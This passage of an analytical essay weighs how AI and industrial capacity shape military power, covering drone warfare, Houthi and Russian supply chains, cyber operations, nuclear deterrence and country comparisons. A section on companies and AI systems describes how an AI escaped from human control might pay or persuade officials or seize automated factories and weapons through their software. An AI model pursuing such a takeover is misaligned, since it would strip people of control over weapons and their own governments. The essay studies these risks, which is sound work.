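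China's record with aircraft carriers suggests that it also takes a long time to learn to use complex systems. Horowitz noted in 2018 that the Chinese navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to become competent. But China is reportedly already training soldiers to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in enemy algorithms. According to Ding and Dafoe's theory, it also benefits from its large civilian AI industry. Its lack of recent combat is a disadvantage under Biddle's theory.

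### The Gillis' predictions ten years on

In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), the Gillis made predictions specific enough to check. They were skeptical of Turkish and Iranian drones, and pointed out that Turkey had not yet built its own version of the American Predator, then 20 years old. Four years later, Turkish drones helped Azerbaijan win in Nagorno-Karabakh. The American military has since copied an Iranian drone.

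They also wrote that mortars and car bombs were much more cost-effective than drones for terrorist groups. In May 2026, Hezbollah released footage of a fibre-optic FPV drone hitting a heavily armoured Israeli personnel carrier. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that drone warfare has spread to Myanmar, Sudan, Mali and Mexico. According to Goxho (2026), know-how is now spreading from Ukraine to the Sahel faster and further than any from the battle of Mosul, where the Islamic State improvised its own drones.

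The predictions failed because the Gillis were thinking of large aircraft with satellite links and command centres. They had argued that weapon makers could not easily borrow experience from other industries, but makers of small drones borrowed nearly everything, from phone cameras to hobbyists' motors.

Their scepticism holds up better for advanced systems, as the Fire Scout shows. They were also partly right about infrastructure, which a force can rent but may lose during a war. In 2016 they said most countries could not fly drones much beyond 100 km because they had no communications satellites. Russia got round this by steering long-range drones over Starlink, a commercial American network, until Ukraine managed to restrict its access in February 2026.

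Simple countermeasures were less reliable than the Gillis expected. Jamming stopped many drones, but Ukraine and Russia responded with fibre-optic cables and onboard guidance. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Fried (2025) doubts that aerial drones will dominate for long, because defences are developing rapidly.

The Gillis' broadest claim was that drones would neither cause regional instability nor change the global distribution of power. The claim about regional instability is hard to defend after Nagorno-Karabakh, but the one about global power has held up so far, since no country has used drones to disarm a major power. Their 2022 work with Calcara is also harder to refute with evidence from Ukraine, because it covers only drones heavier than 600 kg.

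### Whether AI could do the integration itself

A highly capable model could take over much of this work. It could write the software that connects each drone to each radio and assign frequencies and airspace minute by minute. It could also draft contracts and manuals, tutor pilots, and run thousands of simulated battles to look for better tactics.

This weakens the comparison with electricity. Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows the same timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. But much of electricity's delay came from having to train electrical engineers and redesign factories. Unlike a dynamo, AI can do some of the engineering and teach people the rest. Ding and Dafoe also cite evidence that such delays have shortened over time.

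AI could also reduce the need for integration. If one person could supervise ten drones, Ukraine would need 5,000 new operators to do the work of 50,000 pilots. But Steckler expects a larger robotic force to need more engineers, mechanics and planners, so the overall reduction in personnel would be smaller.

Other work would still take time. The US Navy records only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. AI could sort and label the recorded data, but it can't recover the rest. Engineers would still have to fly drones through rain, smoke and jamming to find out how they fail. Mechanics would need spare parts in the right place. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch larger drones break after about 20 launches.

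People also need experience to learn how far to trust a machine. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Horowitz describes research with Lauren Kahn which found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew more judged it better. If a system is right 80% of the time but its crew treats it as 95% reliable, it will make four times as many mistakes as the crew expects. Training can correct this, but the crew has to see the system fail in exercises before it fails in battle.

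Authorizing changes is the hardest part to speed up. A model could design a better air force overnight, but a government would still have to close bases, retire aircraft and end the careers of some of the people it relies on. The government could hand these decisions to the AI as well, which would save time but remove the people best placed to notice that the plan was wrong. Little public evidence exists yet of any military trying this, so estimates of the time AI would save are guesses.

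### Rich states, flexible states and states at war

Evidence since 2022 suggests that states at war have an advantage in putting cheap weapons to use. Ukraine and Russia differ in wealth and organisation, yet both adapted faster than richer countries at peace. They learned within days of fighting whether a weapon worked, and keeping old methods became more dangerous than changing them. Flexibility helped Ukraine move early, but Russia's example suggests that a rigid state can compensate with central direction once it is losing men and equipment.

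Other countries can obtain some of this experience without fighting. A Ukrainian company working with a British partner earned the top score, 99.3 out of 100, in the first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition. But other countries can't copy everything, because Ukraine's methods suit a long land front. An American force in the western Pacific, for example, would need drones that can cross hundreds of kilometres of sea.

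Rich states that start early have an advantage in complex systems. Even at war, Ukraine could not master the F-16 in a few weeks, and a poor country at war would not be able to assemble satellites, missile defences and unmanned combat aircraft in time to use them. Decisive military capability against a major power probably requires several such systems working together. As Replicator showed, money alone won't provide that capability, so the best-placed country is a rich one willing to reorganise before a war begins.

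Faster industrial growth would make slow adoption a greater disadvantage. If a country's industry doubled every year and its armed forces took three years to learn to use a new arsenal, its factories could produce eight times as much at the end of the training as at the start.

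## Gaining military power without a large industry

A holder of AI needs factories less if it can get weapons from others or do damage without them. Foreign suppliers have helped Russia mass-produce long-range drones and have turned a poor armed group into a threat to world shipping. Cyberattacks depend more on computers than on explosives plants, and a small nuclear arsenal can protect a country from a rival that could easily outproduce it. A company or an AI system might also take control of weapons that others have built.

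### Iranian drones in Russian factories

Russia began using Iranian Shahed drones against Ukraine in September 2022. Later that year it agreed to pay $1.75 billion for the right to build them at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, Alabuga at first assembled parts from Iran. Russian engineers there and at a second plant in Izhevsk then replaced those parts.

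| Part | Drones of 2022 | Later Russian versions |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Iranian, with a honeycomb lining | Foam lining, then two new airframes in 2026 |
| Engine | Iranian copy of a German piston engine | Chinese copies of the same engine, and Chinese jet engines for faster models |
| Satellite navigation | Iranian | Russian or Chinese |
| Flight controller | Iranian | Russian |
| Warhead | Iranian | Several Russian types |

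By August 2025 Alabuga was making more than 5,500 drones a month and had cut the cost of each from $200,000 to $70,000, according to NDTV's *Russia Builds Shahed-136 Drones Independently, Tensions With Iran Rise* (2025). If those figures are right, the savings would cover the $1.75 billion after about 13,500 drones, which is less than three months' output.

Iran lost most of its leverage over Russia in the process. Lamson and Notte (2025) conclude that Russia's reliance on Iran has peaked, and NDTV reports that Iran was uneasy about losing control of its drone design. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* says Russia now exports improved versions back to Iran.

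China has kept its leverage because it sells engines and electronics that Russia needs for every new drone. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia depends entirely on Chinese jet engines for its newest models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*. At 3,000 drones a month and one engine per drone, Russia would need to stockpile 36,000 engines to cover a year. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to these sales, but CSIS also identifies the engines as Chinese.

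Russia already had a large arms industry, so this case shows that imports can save a country years of development. It is weaker evidence about a country with no arms industry.

### How the Houthis built an arsenal

The Houthis are an armed movement that controls the northwest of Yemen, one of the world's poorest countries. When they took the capital in 2014, their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. They have since launched more than 1,800 missile and drone strikes, some at targets 2,600 km away.

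The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* explains how the Houthis gained military power without a large industry, using about 150 interviews and a database of almost 140 seizures of goods bound for the group. In 2024 and 2025, more than 80% of the seized items were parts, materials or equipment for making weapons. In August 2025, Yemeni authorities intercepted a consignment of 44 shipping containers. Shipments seized around that time included computer-controlled lathes, welding robots and machines for making circuit boards.

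The Houthis can now make missile bodies, rocket fuel and explosives, but they still get missile designs, guidance systems and motors from Iran. Some missiles arrive as kits with assembly instructions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis expand Red Sea threat with Iranian weapons, foreign tech*. The labels on the parts give the missiles' Iranian names rather than their Houthi ones.

About 35% of the items seized between 2021 and 2025 came from China and 21% from Iran. These figures are a poor guide to which country matters more, because each item counts equally, whether it is a bag of chemicals or a guidance system. They also exclude everything that was not intercepted. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but the authorities have seized only five motors for such missiles.

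One case gives a rough idea of how much smuggled material reaches the Houthis. In June 2025, Yemeni forces seized a boat carrying about 750 tons of weapons, parts and chemicals. Its crew reportedly said it had made the same trip 12 times in the previous 18 months. If the earlier loads were similar, about 9,000 tons had arrived before the seizure, and the authorities caught one load in 13. The Houthis' suppliers could make up for losses on that scale by sending about 8% more.

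These weapons have given the Houthis considerable power to hurt and coerce. Their attacks helped push Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to look for a way out of the Yemen war. The Houthis have also shot down as many as 25 American Reaper drones, together worth more than $750 million. In 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis for about two months and then agreed to a truce.

The Houthis can also take territory from a divided opponent. In September 2026 they captured the port of Mocha and moved down the Red Sea coast (Alashray, Brunnstrom and Choukeir, 2026, *Houthis advance along Yemeni coast, threaten Saudi oil exports*). Iran supplied arms and advice for the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran directed Houthi advance to seize Yemen's Red Sea coast*. *Houthis Lose Ground Along Strategic Bab Al Mandeb Strait In Saudi-Backed Counteroffensive* (Altman, 2026) reports that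 a Saudi-backed counteroffensive was reversing some of these gains in early October. By late November the Houthis were advancing again, this time towards Aden (The Jerusalem Post, *Houthi advance toward Aden threatens Saudi Arabia, global shipping*). These advances have not brought them close to disarming Saudi Arabia, let alone the United States.

### What a supplier can take back

A supplier can't take back a design or a skill once the buyer has learned it, as Iran found. Nor can it take back an AI model that someone has copied. Weapons and parts give the supplier more leverage because the buyer uses them up. Ukraine could keep flying its drones for some time after an embargo on parts, but a few heavy missile attacks could exhaust its Patriot interceptors.

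A supplier can cut off a service immediately. In March 2025, the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. A country can stockpile shells, but it can't stockpile satellite images that haven't been taken yet. A company or government that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw access just as easily.

Third parties can interfere too. The Jerusalem Post judged in September that a naval blockade of Iran would probably make it harder for the Houthis to get weapons. The November advance shows that the blockade had not stopped them by then, though they may have been using up old stocks. The Century Foundation found that when the authorities close one route, the Houthis and their Iranian backers quickly switch to others. Ordinary machine parts are much easier to smuggle than an air-defence radar would be, because smugglers can mix them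 with legal cargo.

AI could help a buyer find new sellers, disguise orders or redesign a weapon around a missing part, but it could not make a jet engine without a factory. Even a generous ally is unlikely to provide decisive capability against a major power, because that would require large numbers of missile defences, satellites and long-range weapons. The United States and China are the countries best able to supply all of these, and each would have good reason to keep control of them. A buyer might win a war with such help, but its supplier would influence when the war started and how it ended.

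### Cyber operations without follow-up forces

An actor with AI but no arms industry can still rent computers and attack networks. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a demonstration that AI can find software vulnerabilities. Pimpale thinks attacks using this ability could confuse or delay a nuclear power's early-warning systems but are unlikely to take them over completely.

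An attacker with very little industry could do enormous economic damage with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed all of a country's critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues list such a weapon among those that might subdue rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, but nobody has demonstrated one.

Lasting military effects are harder to achieve. In the Perry World House collection, Fearon argues that disabling an enemy's command networks would work only until the enemy restored them. To disarm the enemy permanently, the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government. Malicious software can also damage machines, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iranian uranium centrifuges. Fearon expects such damage to be temporary too, though repairs could take much longer.

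Suppose a cyberattack blinds a country's air defences for three days, and the country has 300 missile launchers. An attacker that can hit 20 launchers a day will destroy 60 before the defences recover, while one that can hit 100 a day will destroy all 300. Better hacking might keep the defences down for longer, but the number of strikes per day depends on aircraft and missiles. So cyber operations add most to the power of a country that already has a large arsenal.

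Fearon accepts that if one country could remove every intruder from its own networks while shutting down its enemy's, its conventional forces would be far more effective in the short run. But defenders can also use AI to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit, and they can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks. Fearon wrote in 2025, before Mythos, and gives reasons instead of measurements, so newer models could make outages longer than Fearon expects, but an attacker would still need follow-up forces.

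Cyber operations are more useful to a weak holder for deterrence. Commanders who suspect that somebody has penetrated their systems can't be sure that a complicated invasion will go as planned. Fearon suggests that this doubt could even make war slightly less likely if both sides have it.

AI might also give more people access to weapons capable of mass casualties. Fearon worries about this more than about AI-assisted conquest, especially if the weapons are in the hands of individuals and small groups. Such weapons could do this harm without a large arms industry, but they can't hold territory or reliably disarm an opponent. States that used them would risk retaliation and harm to their own people, while a small group with no territory to lose would be harder to deter.

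### Nuclear deterrence as a limit on industrial power

Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the most damage on the enemy's cities. A country's ability to resist invasion therefore depended on the size of its forces and the economy that supplied them. Nuclear weapons ended this dependence, because an attacker with 100 times as many drones could destroy a small nuclear power's army and still lose several of its own cities.

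Fearon therefore compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and skill matter most. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Even very fast economic growth would not let a country safely invade North Korea, because North Korea's rulers would be fighting for survival.

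Nuclear weapons protect a country less when less is at stake. Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from smuggling drones into Russia and attacking airfields with them. A country with superior industry might also seize a remote island or border area from a nuclear power if it judged that the nuclear power would not risk a nuclear war over it.

Few countries can use nuclear weapons to gain military power without a large industry. The weapons need a specialised industry, though a much smaller one than a long conventional war does. A country without them can rely on a nuclear-armed ally, but the ally's guarantee deters an attacker only if the attacker believes the ally would risk its own cities.

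A small nuclear arsenal works as long as enough of it would survive an attack. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, each with one warhead, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%.

To have a 90% chance of complete success, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher. If missile defence stopped nine out of ten surviving missiles, a 99% chance per launcher would be enough.

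In reality the chances would not be independent, since one mistake about how submarines hide could let several of them survive. Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse such an attack in full, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the attack's chance of success. The defender can also add decoys, move its weapons at random and develop other ways to deliver them. Russia, for example, is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

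*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would seem worthwhile. Let *π* be the probability of disarming the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of the attempt. The attacker breaks even when the value of winning is

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, victory must be worth 1,020 when *π* is 50%, about 122 when it is 90%, and about 20 when it is 99%. Raising *π* from 90% to 99% thus cuts the threshold to about a sixth. But leaders act on their own estimate of *π*, so an AI adviser that overestimates it could lower the threshold as much as a real breakthrough would.

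The paper then assumes that the first country to develop AGI would dominate every other country completely, so the threat of retaliation would disappear. That assumption needs a lot of support.

### Two conditions for a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if military capability made an extremely rapid leap and the new capability undermined nuclear deterrence.

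The leap has to be rapid because slower progress would give rivals time to build their own systems, steal the leader's work or attack its data centres. If AI spread gradually through the economy, a country that was good at using it could stay roughly level with the country that invented it.

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence have to assume that it would meet these conditions, as Katzke and Futerman point out. The two do not argue for this assumption themselves, but they say it makes the race more dangerous. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack before the project was finished.

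Pimpale argues that a country with a large lead in AI could meet the second condition by the mid-2030s. It would use satellites to search for submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, accurate missiles to destroy launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop whatever survived. These projects have been too expensive until now, but Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by doing most of the design, management and paperwork.

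The accounts that Pimpale cites don't support a tenfold cost reduction on their own. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, 31% to 51% of spending goes on making and launching the products. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects some of this to come from cheaper components, because a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Such savings are plausible for parts that companies make in small numbers, but less so for metal and propellant.

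Pimpale also gives an example in which the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops still costs $1 million. If the price fell tenfold instead, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and the shield would break even only if every interceptor hit.

A country would need a great deal of industry to carry out this plan. Tens of thousands of interceptors need rockets to launch them, and fleets of underwater drones need batteries and motors. A small state with a copied model could do none of this in time. Construction would also take years and be visible from space, which makes a sudden gain in military power less likely. If the plan worked, industry would matter even more to military power, because small nuclear powers would lose their best protection against large industrial ones.

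However, the defender may not have time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that countries take a very long time to modify their nuclear forces, so an adversary with faster science might find weaknesses faster than the defender could fix them. It also says that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of an arms race. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also say that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence.

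Existing deterrents are likely to last through the early years of a lead in AI, but it would be rash to assume they will last through decades of much faster research. Fear could create dangers sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the mere impression that a rival can find nuclear submarines could undermine deterrence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are losing ground might automate their nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automation could make retaliation more certain, but an error or an enemy's manipulation could then start a nuclear war.

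### Companies and AI systems

A company that develops the best AI owns few weapons factories and no nuclear weapons. It depends on a state to protect its data centres, and that state can regulate it or take it over. To gain military power, it would have to build an industry, hire one or take control of one that already exists.

Davidson considers the first possibility in an appendix to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI for months or years. It might get this by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power, or by sabotaging its competitors. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before the monopoly ended, without the government intervening.

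Even if the company started with $1 trillion of capital, it would have to double that capital every month to overtake everybody else during a nine-month lead. If the capital doubled every three months, still an extraordinarily fast rate, the company would have only 2% of what everybody else had. Davidson calls the starting $1 trillion a generous assumption and considers the scenario plausible but unlikely. In a later note, Davidson says it has become more plausible, because the company might have far better AI when it starts building than the example assumes.

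The assumption about the government is at least as doubtful as the one about growth. A government would notice a company acquiring factories on this scale and would have strong security reasons to intervene. It could intervene with ordinary police and soldiers unless the company already had its own forces or controlled the government's forces.

A group that took control of an existing arsenal would not need to build new factories. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could defeat foreign armies, the few people who controlled it would have a similar advantage over the rest of their own country, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Those people, who might be company managers, officials or a head of state, could take over missiles, factories and even nuclear weapons that took the country decades to build.

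Such a takeover could work only if armed forces relied on AI that obeyed its controllers rather than the law, and if the people who could stop it failed to notice or act. Nobody has carried one out. But the need for a large industry would not prevent one, because the industry already exists.

An AI system that had escaped human control would face similar choices. It could pay people to make weapons, but large orders for explosives or missile parts attract attention. It could also try to persuade officials or officers to act for it, and it might need only a few in the right positions. Fearon's doubt is about whether AI could win over huge majorities of a population, which he considers fanciful.

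An AI system could also try to seize factories and weapons through their software. Automation could make this easier for factories. Most factories today would stop without their workers, but if robots did all the work, whoever controlled the software could keep a plant running without anyone's consent, at least until its owner cut off the power or the supply of materials.

In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller of RAND judges that, at least in the near term, AI is unlikely to take control of military forces on a large scale and start wars on its own, and can be prevented from doing so. This is reasonable while people operate most weapons and can disconnect the rest. It will become less reassuring if armed forces give AI control of more weapons to keep up with their rivals.

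## Which countries meet the requirements

A company or an AI system seeking military power would still need weapons from some country's factories, so applying the industrial filter means asking which countries have enough industry. Ferguson names the United States and China but doesn't say how much industry is enough. The levels below are illustrative guesses at what a country would need for a long war against a major power.

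| Requirement | Level |
|---|---|
| Small attack drones | 100,000 a month |
| Missiles | 50 long-range missiles and 50 ballistic-missile interceptors a month |
| Electricity | 5 GW for AI computing, taking no more than 10% of the country's supply |
| Robots | 20,000 new factory robots a year |
| Military integration | Large-scale use of new drones or AI systems in war within about a year |

The drone requirement is about a fifth of Ukraine's current rate. American factories make about 60 Patriot and THAAD interceptors a month. Five gigawatts of computing would use 44 TWh a year, and a country meets the electricity requirement if it uses at least ten times that, or 440 TWh. The robot requirement is slightly below the number Germany installs.

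### How much each country manufactures

The usual measure of industrial size is manufacturing value added, which is what factories sell minus what they pay for materials and services. According to World Bank figures for 2024 compiled by Cargoson, a logistics software company, China accounted for 27.7% of the world total and the United States for 17.3%. Japan came third with 5.2%, less than a third of the American share.

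These figures are a poor guide to weapons output because they also count food, clothing and medicines. Saudi Arabia manufactures 12 times as much as Ukraine but has a far smaller drone industry. The figures also depend on prices, which differ between countries. *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026) repeats a claim that Russia's productive capacity exceeds Germany's, yet German factories added $830 billion of value and Russian ones $288 billion. Russian prices would have to be about a third of German prices for the two countries' output to be equal. The claim is more believable for artillery shells, where Russia leads.

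*The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, covers only ten advanced industries. China had 24.9% of these industries' world output in 2022 and the United States had 22.3%. But software and other information services made up almost a third of the American total. Without them, China's share was nearly 29% and the American share was between 17% and 19%. These adjusted shares are a better comparison of the two countries' capacity to build weapons.

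An index described in *China becomes the world's fourth manufacturing power* (Li, 2025) ranks the countries differently. The United States scores 191, while Germany, China and Japan score between 120 and 140. Because China scores about the same as Germany, the index must measure more than volume, so China's lead is probably clearer in quantity than in quality.

### Five requirements in sixteen cases

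In the table, "Home" means a country meets the level with its own products and parts. "Imports" means it meets the level, or could within two years, with foreign parts, weapons or rented computers from a seller other than its enemy. "No" means it probably couldn't do so even with imports. A question mark marks an uncertain figure or rating. The electricity figures with question marks are round estimates, and many of the ratings are judgements that better data could change.

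| | Manufacturing, 2024 ($ billion) | Drones | Missiles | Electricity (TWh a year) | Robots (installed in 2025) | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,661 | Home | Home? | Home (10,573) | Home (354,000) | Unproven |
| United States | 2,913 | Imports | Imports | Home (4,500) | Imports (38,500) | Proven |
| Japan | 867 | Imports | No | Home (1,000?) | Home (36,200) | Unproven |
| Germany | 830 | Imports | No | Home (500?) | Home (25,000) | Unproven |
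| India | 490 | Imports | No? | Home (2,100) | No (10,500) | Unproven |
| South Korea | 416 | Imports | Home? | Home (600?) | Imports (30,000) | Unproven |
| France | 298 | Imports | No? | Home (450?) | No (4,500) | Unproven |
| United Kingdom | 292 | Imports | No? | Imports (322) | No? | Unproven |
| Russia | 288 | Imports | Imports? | Home (1,200) | No? | Proven |
| Saudi Arabia and UAE | 249 | Imports? | No | Home (590) | No? | Unproven |
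| Turkey | 219 | Imports? | No? | Imports (360?) | No? | Proven? |
| Iran | 79 | Imports? | No | No (380?) | No? | Proven? |
| Israel | 60 | Imports? | No? | Imports (75?) | No? | Proven |
| Ukraine | 16 | Imports | No | Imports (100?) | No? | Proven |
| Taiwan | No figure | Imports | No? | Imports (290?) | No? | Unproven |
| North Korea | No figure | Imports? | No? | No (25?) | No? | Unproven |

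No country gets a "No" for drones, because Ukraine has shown how fast a small industry can grow. By 2024 it was making about 180,000 drones a month, with less manufacturing than any other country in the table that has a figure. A country at peace might take much longer. Reliance on Chinese magnets need not stop a country from reaching the level chosen here, 1.2 million drones a year. With four motors per drone and 10 grams of magnets per motor, that many drones need 48 tonnes of magnets, and the 2% of rare earths refined outside China would be enough for thousands of tonnes.

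### Whether the United States or China could do it alone

Under the strictest rule, a country must meet every requirement at home. The United States fails three of the five. It buys most of its industrial robots from foreign makers, its Patriot missile motors need Czech thread and French fabric, and it can't yet make drones in large numbers. American Affairs' *No Solvency, No Security* cites a Pentagon estimate that American industry could build only 100,000 drones a year. Its author works for the weapons maker Anduril, which benefits from such warnings, but the Pentagon's recent orders are not much larger than that.

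The dependence goes well beyond drones. More than 80,000 components in about 1,900 American weapons systems need minerals that China controls, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. The count doesn't show how many components would run out in a war, or how soon, because some have stockpiles or substitutes.

China comes closer to meeting the requirements. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, and Chinese suppliers provide more than half of the robots the country installs. But Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* notes that China still depends on foreign high-tech inputs, and that its leaders are well aware of this. The most important of these inputs are the machines that make advanced chips. China can make chips good enough for drone guidance with machines it already has, so this dependence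 limits its AI data centres more than its weapons. But if those machines broke down and foreign firms refused to repair them, China could run short of chips for weapons too.

China's military is also unproven. Ferguson calls it severely deficient in training data for military AI, and thinks the data it probably gets from Russia, Iran and hacking are much worse than what Ukraine, the United States or Israel has. No country therefore meets the strictest rule, and only China would meet it if we assumed that its forces would fight well and ignored its imported chip tools.

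### What removes the other countries

Under the second rule, a country may use allies and imports. Only the United States passes with no question marks and a proven military. It makes too few drones today, so it depends on the two-year allowance. China and South Korea pass if doubts are resolved in their favor. The next table shows what each country lacks, apart from proof in war.

| Missing requirement | Countries |
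|---|---|
| None | United States, China, South Korea |
| Missiles | Japan, Germany |
| Robots | Russia |
| Missiles and robots | Ukraine, Israel, Turkey, Taiwan, France, United Kingdom, India, Saudi Arabia and UAE |
| Missiles, robots and electricity | Iran, North Korea |

The missile requirement rules out 12 of the 16 countries, mostly because it includes interceptors. More spending wouldn't solve this within two years, since Patriot buyers are already waiting for deliveries. If the requirement covered only offensive missiles, Japan and Germany would have a good chance of passing, and Iran would no longer fail it.

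Robots are the most doubtful requirement. Russia has fought a large war since 2022 with few robots, so they matter mainly in a future war in which automated factories expand during the fighting. Without the robot requirement, Russia would also pass, relying on Chinese drone parts. It can download Chinese AI models that are free of export controls, so its main AI problem is getting enough computers to run them. Ferguson instead considers Russia the worst placed of the major powers because it lags in chips, data centres and AI models, but that lag would be decisive only if each country had to develop its own AI.

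### The countries in the middle

Comparing a country's arms revenues with its manufacturing value added gives a rough idea of how much of its industry has turned to weapons. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Lopes da Silva, 2026), a fact sheet from a Swedish peace research institute, puts the 2025 arms revenues of the largest American producers at $352 billion. That equals 12% of American manufacturing value added. The share is 16% for Russia, 33% for Israel, 7% for Turkey, 4% for South Korea and 2% for Japan. It is also 2% for China, based on the $98 billion reported from the same data in Sputnik's *中国八家公司进入2025年全球百强军工企业* (2026). Revenue includes services and bought-in parts, and the ranking leaves out smaller firms, so these percentages are useful only for comparing countries.

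South Korea and Japan appear to have a great deal of industry they could still convert to military production. Xinhua's *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026) reports that arms revenues rose 23% at the six large Japanese producers and 18% at the four South Korean ones.

#### South Korea and Japan

South Korea is the best candidate for a third country. It makes its own ballistic missiles and an interceptor, the Cheongung-II, which it has sold to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Its missile output is not public, so this rating could be wrong. ITIF finds that four of South Korea's ten advanced industries are unusually large for its economy and growing in importance, while only one is small and shrinking. No other large producer has a better balance between the two groups.

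But a country that meets the minimum may still be unable to beat the United States or China. South Korea manufactures 9% as much as China. It imports nearly all its oil and gas, and its capital is within range of North Korean artillery. Its forces are large but prepare mainly for a war with North Korea.

Japan manufactures twice as much as South Korea and specialises more in machinery than any other country, so it could help its allies equip factories. Its armed forces have fewer than 250,000 people, which is small for an economy of its size, and they have no recent experience of war. Japan builds some Patriot interceptors under licence, but far fewer than 50 a month.

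#### Turkey and Iran

Turkey has built an arms industry that earns its own money. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s arms revenues hit record $14.5B as growth tops Israel, UAE* (2026) reports that five Turkish firms are now among the world's 100 largest arms producers. Turkish defence and aerospace exports rose 41% to $11.85 billion in the 12 months to November 2026, according to the head of the government's defence procurement agency, cited in Anadolu Ajansı's *Savunma ve havacılık ihracatı 11 ayda 9,3 milyar dolara ulaştı*.

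Exports pay for larger production runs than the Turkish military could afford alone. Turkey has also replaced some foreign parts with domestic ones. When Canada stopped supplying cameras for Turkey's best-known attack drone in 2020, the Turkish company Aselsan supplied a replacement. Turkey lacks a proven defence against ballistic missiles, and this would probably take it the longest to develop.

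Iran has about a third of Turkey's manufacturing output and far fewer willing customers, but its drones and missiles have had more effect on the great powers than Turkey's. Ferguson rejects the conclusion that drone warfare favours smaller countries, arguing that a modernised American military could have found and destroyed most Iranian weapons by sending tens of thousands of AI-guided drones a day.

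At 20,000 drones a day, the first 39 days of the war with Iran would have taken 780,000 drones, nearly four times what the Pentagon's main programme plans to have ordered by February 2027. Ferguson may be right about what a modernised American military could do, but the United States would first have needed a drone industry on the scale of Ukraine's. Drones used against Iran would also need much more range than most of those Ukraine makes.

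#### Israel

Israel shows how much a small country can achieve by integrating AI well. Its three largest arms producers made $20 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026), partly because European countries wanted its air defences. In Gaza, its Lavender system marked about 37,000 people as possible targets, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds reviewing each one. This is evidence of fast adoption, but such short reviews can't catch many errors, and Israel was using the system against Hamas, which had no air force or modern air defences.

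Ferguson thinks Israel has fallen behind in drones. Israel also relies on American aircraft and money, and needed American interceptors to help stop Iranian missiles. It could win a short war against a larger neighbour, but with $60 billion of manufacturing it would struggle to replace its losses in a long one.

#### India

India has the world's fifth-largest manufacturing sector and more than enough electricity, but only three of its firms are among the 100 largest arms producers. They rank 48th, 62nd and 96th, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Global Arms Trade Hits Record $766 Billion* (2026). Many of its weapons need foreign parts. Late engine deliveries from the American company General Electric have delayed its Tejas fighter, and in 2025 its army cancelled orders for 400 drones that contained Chinese components.

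China is also one of India's likeliest enemies, so India has the same problem with parts as the United States, but fewer factories to solve it. Its size still gives it a better chance than most countries. India installs 10,500 robots a year, 15% more than the year before, and at that growth rate it would reach 20,000 a year in about five years.

#### The Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the UAE could together supply 5 GW of computing, but neither could do so alone within the 10% limit. They can afford weapons and robots. But only one of the nine Middle Eastern firms in the ranking, an Emirati company with about $4.5 billion of arms revenue, is from the Gulf. Much of the two countries' manufacturing is oil products, chemicals and metals, which are useful inputs, but producing them doesn't give experience in making motors or guidance systems. To meet the requirements, they would need foreign firms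 to build and run the factories as well as sell them the machines.

#### North Korea and Taiwan

North Korea has no reliable economic statistics and little electricity, yet South Korean intelligence estimates that it has sent Russia millions of artillery shells. A poor state can evidently make simple munitions in bulk if it prioritizes them for decades.

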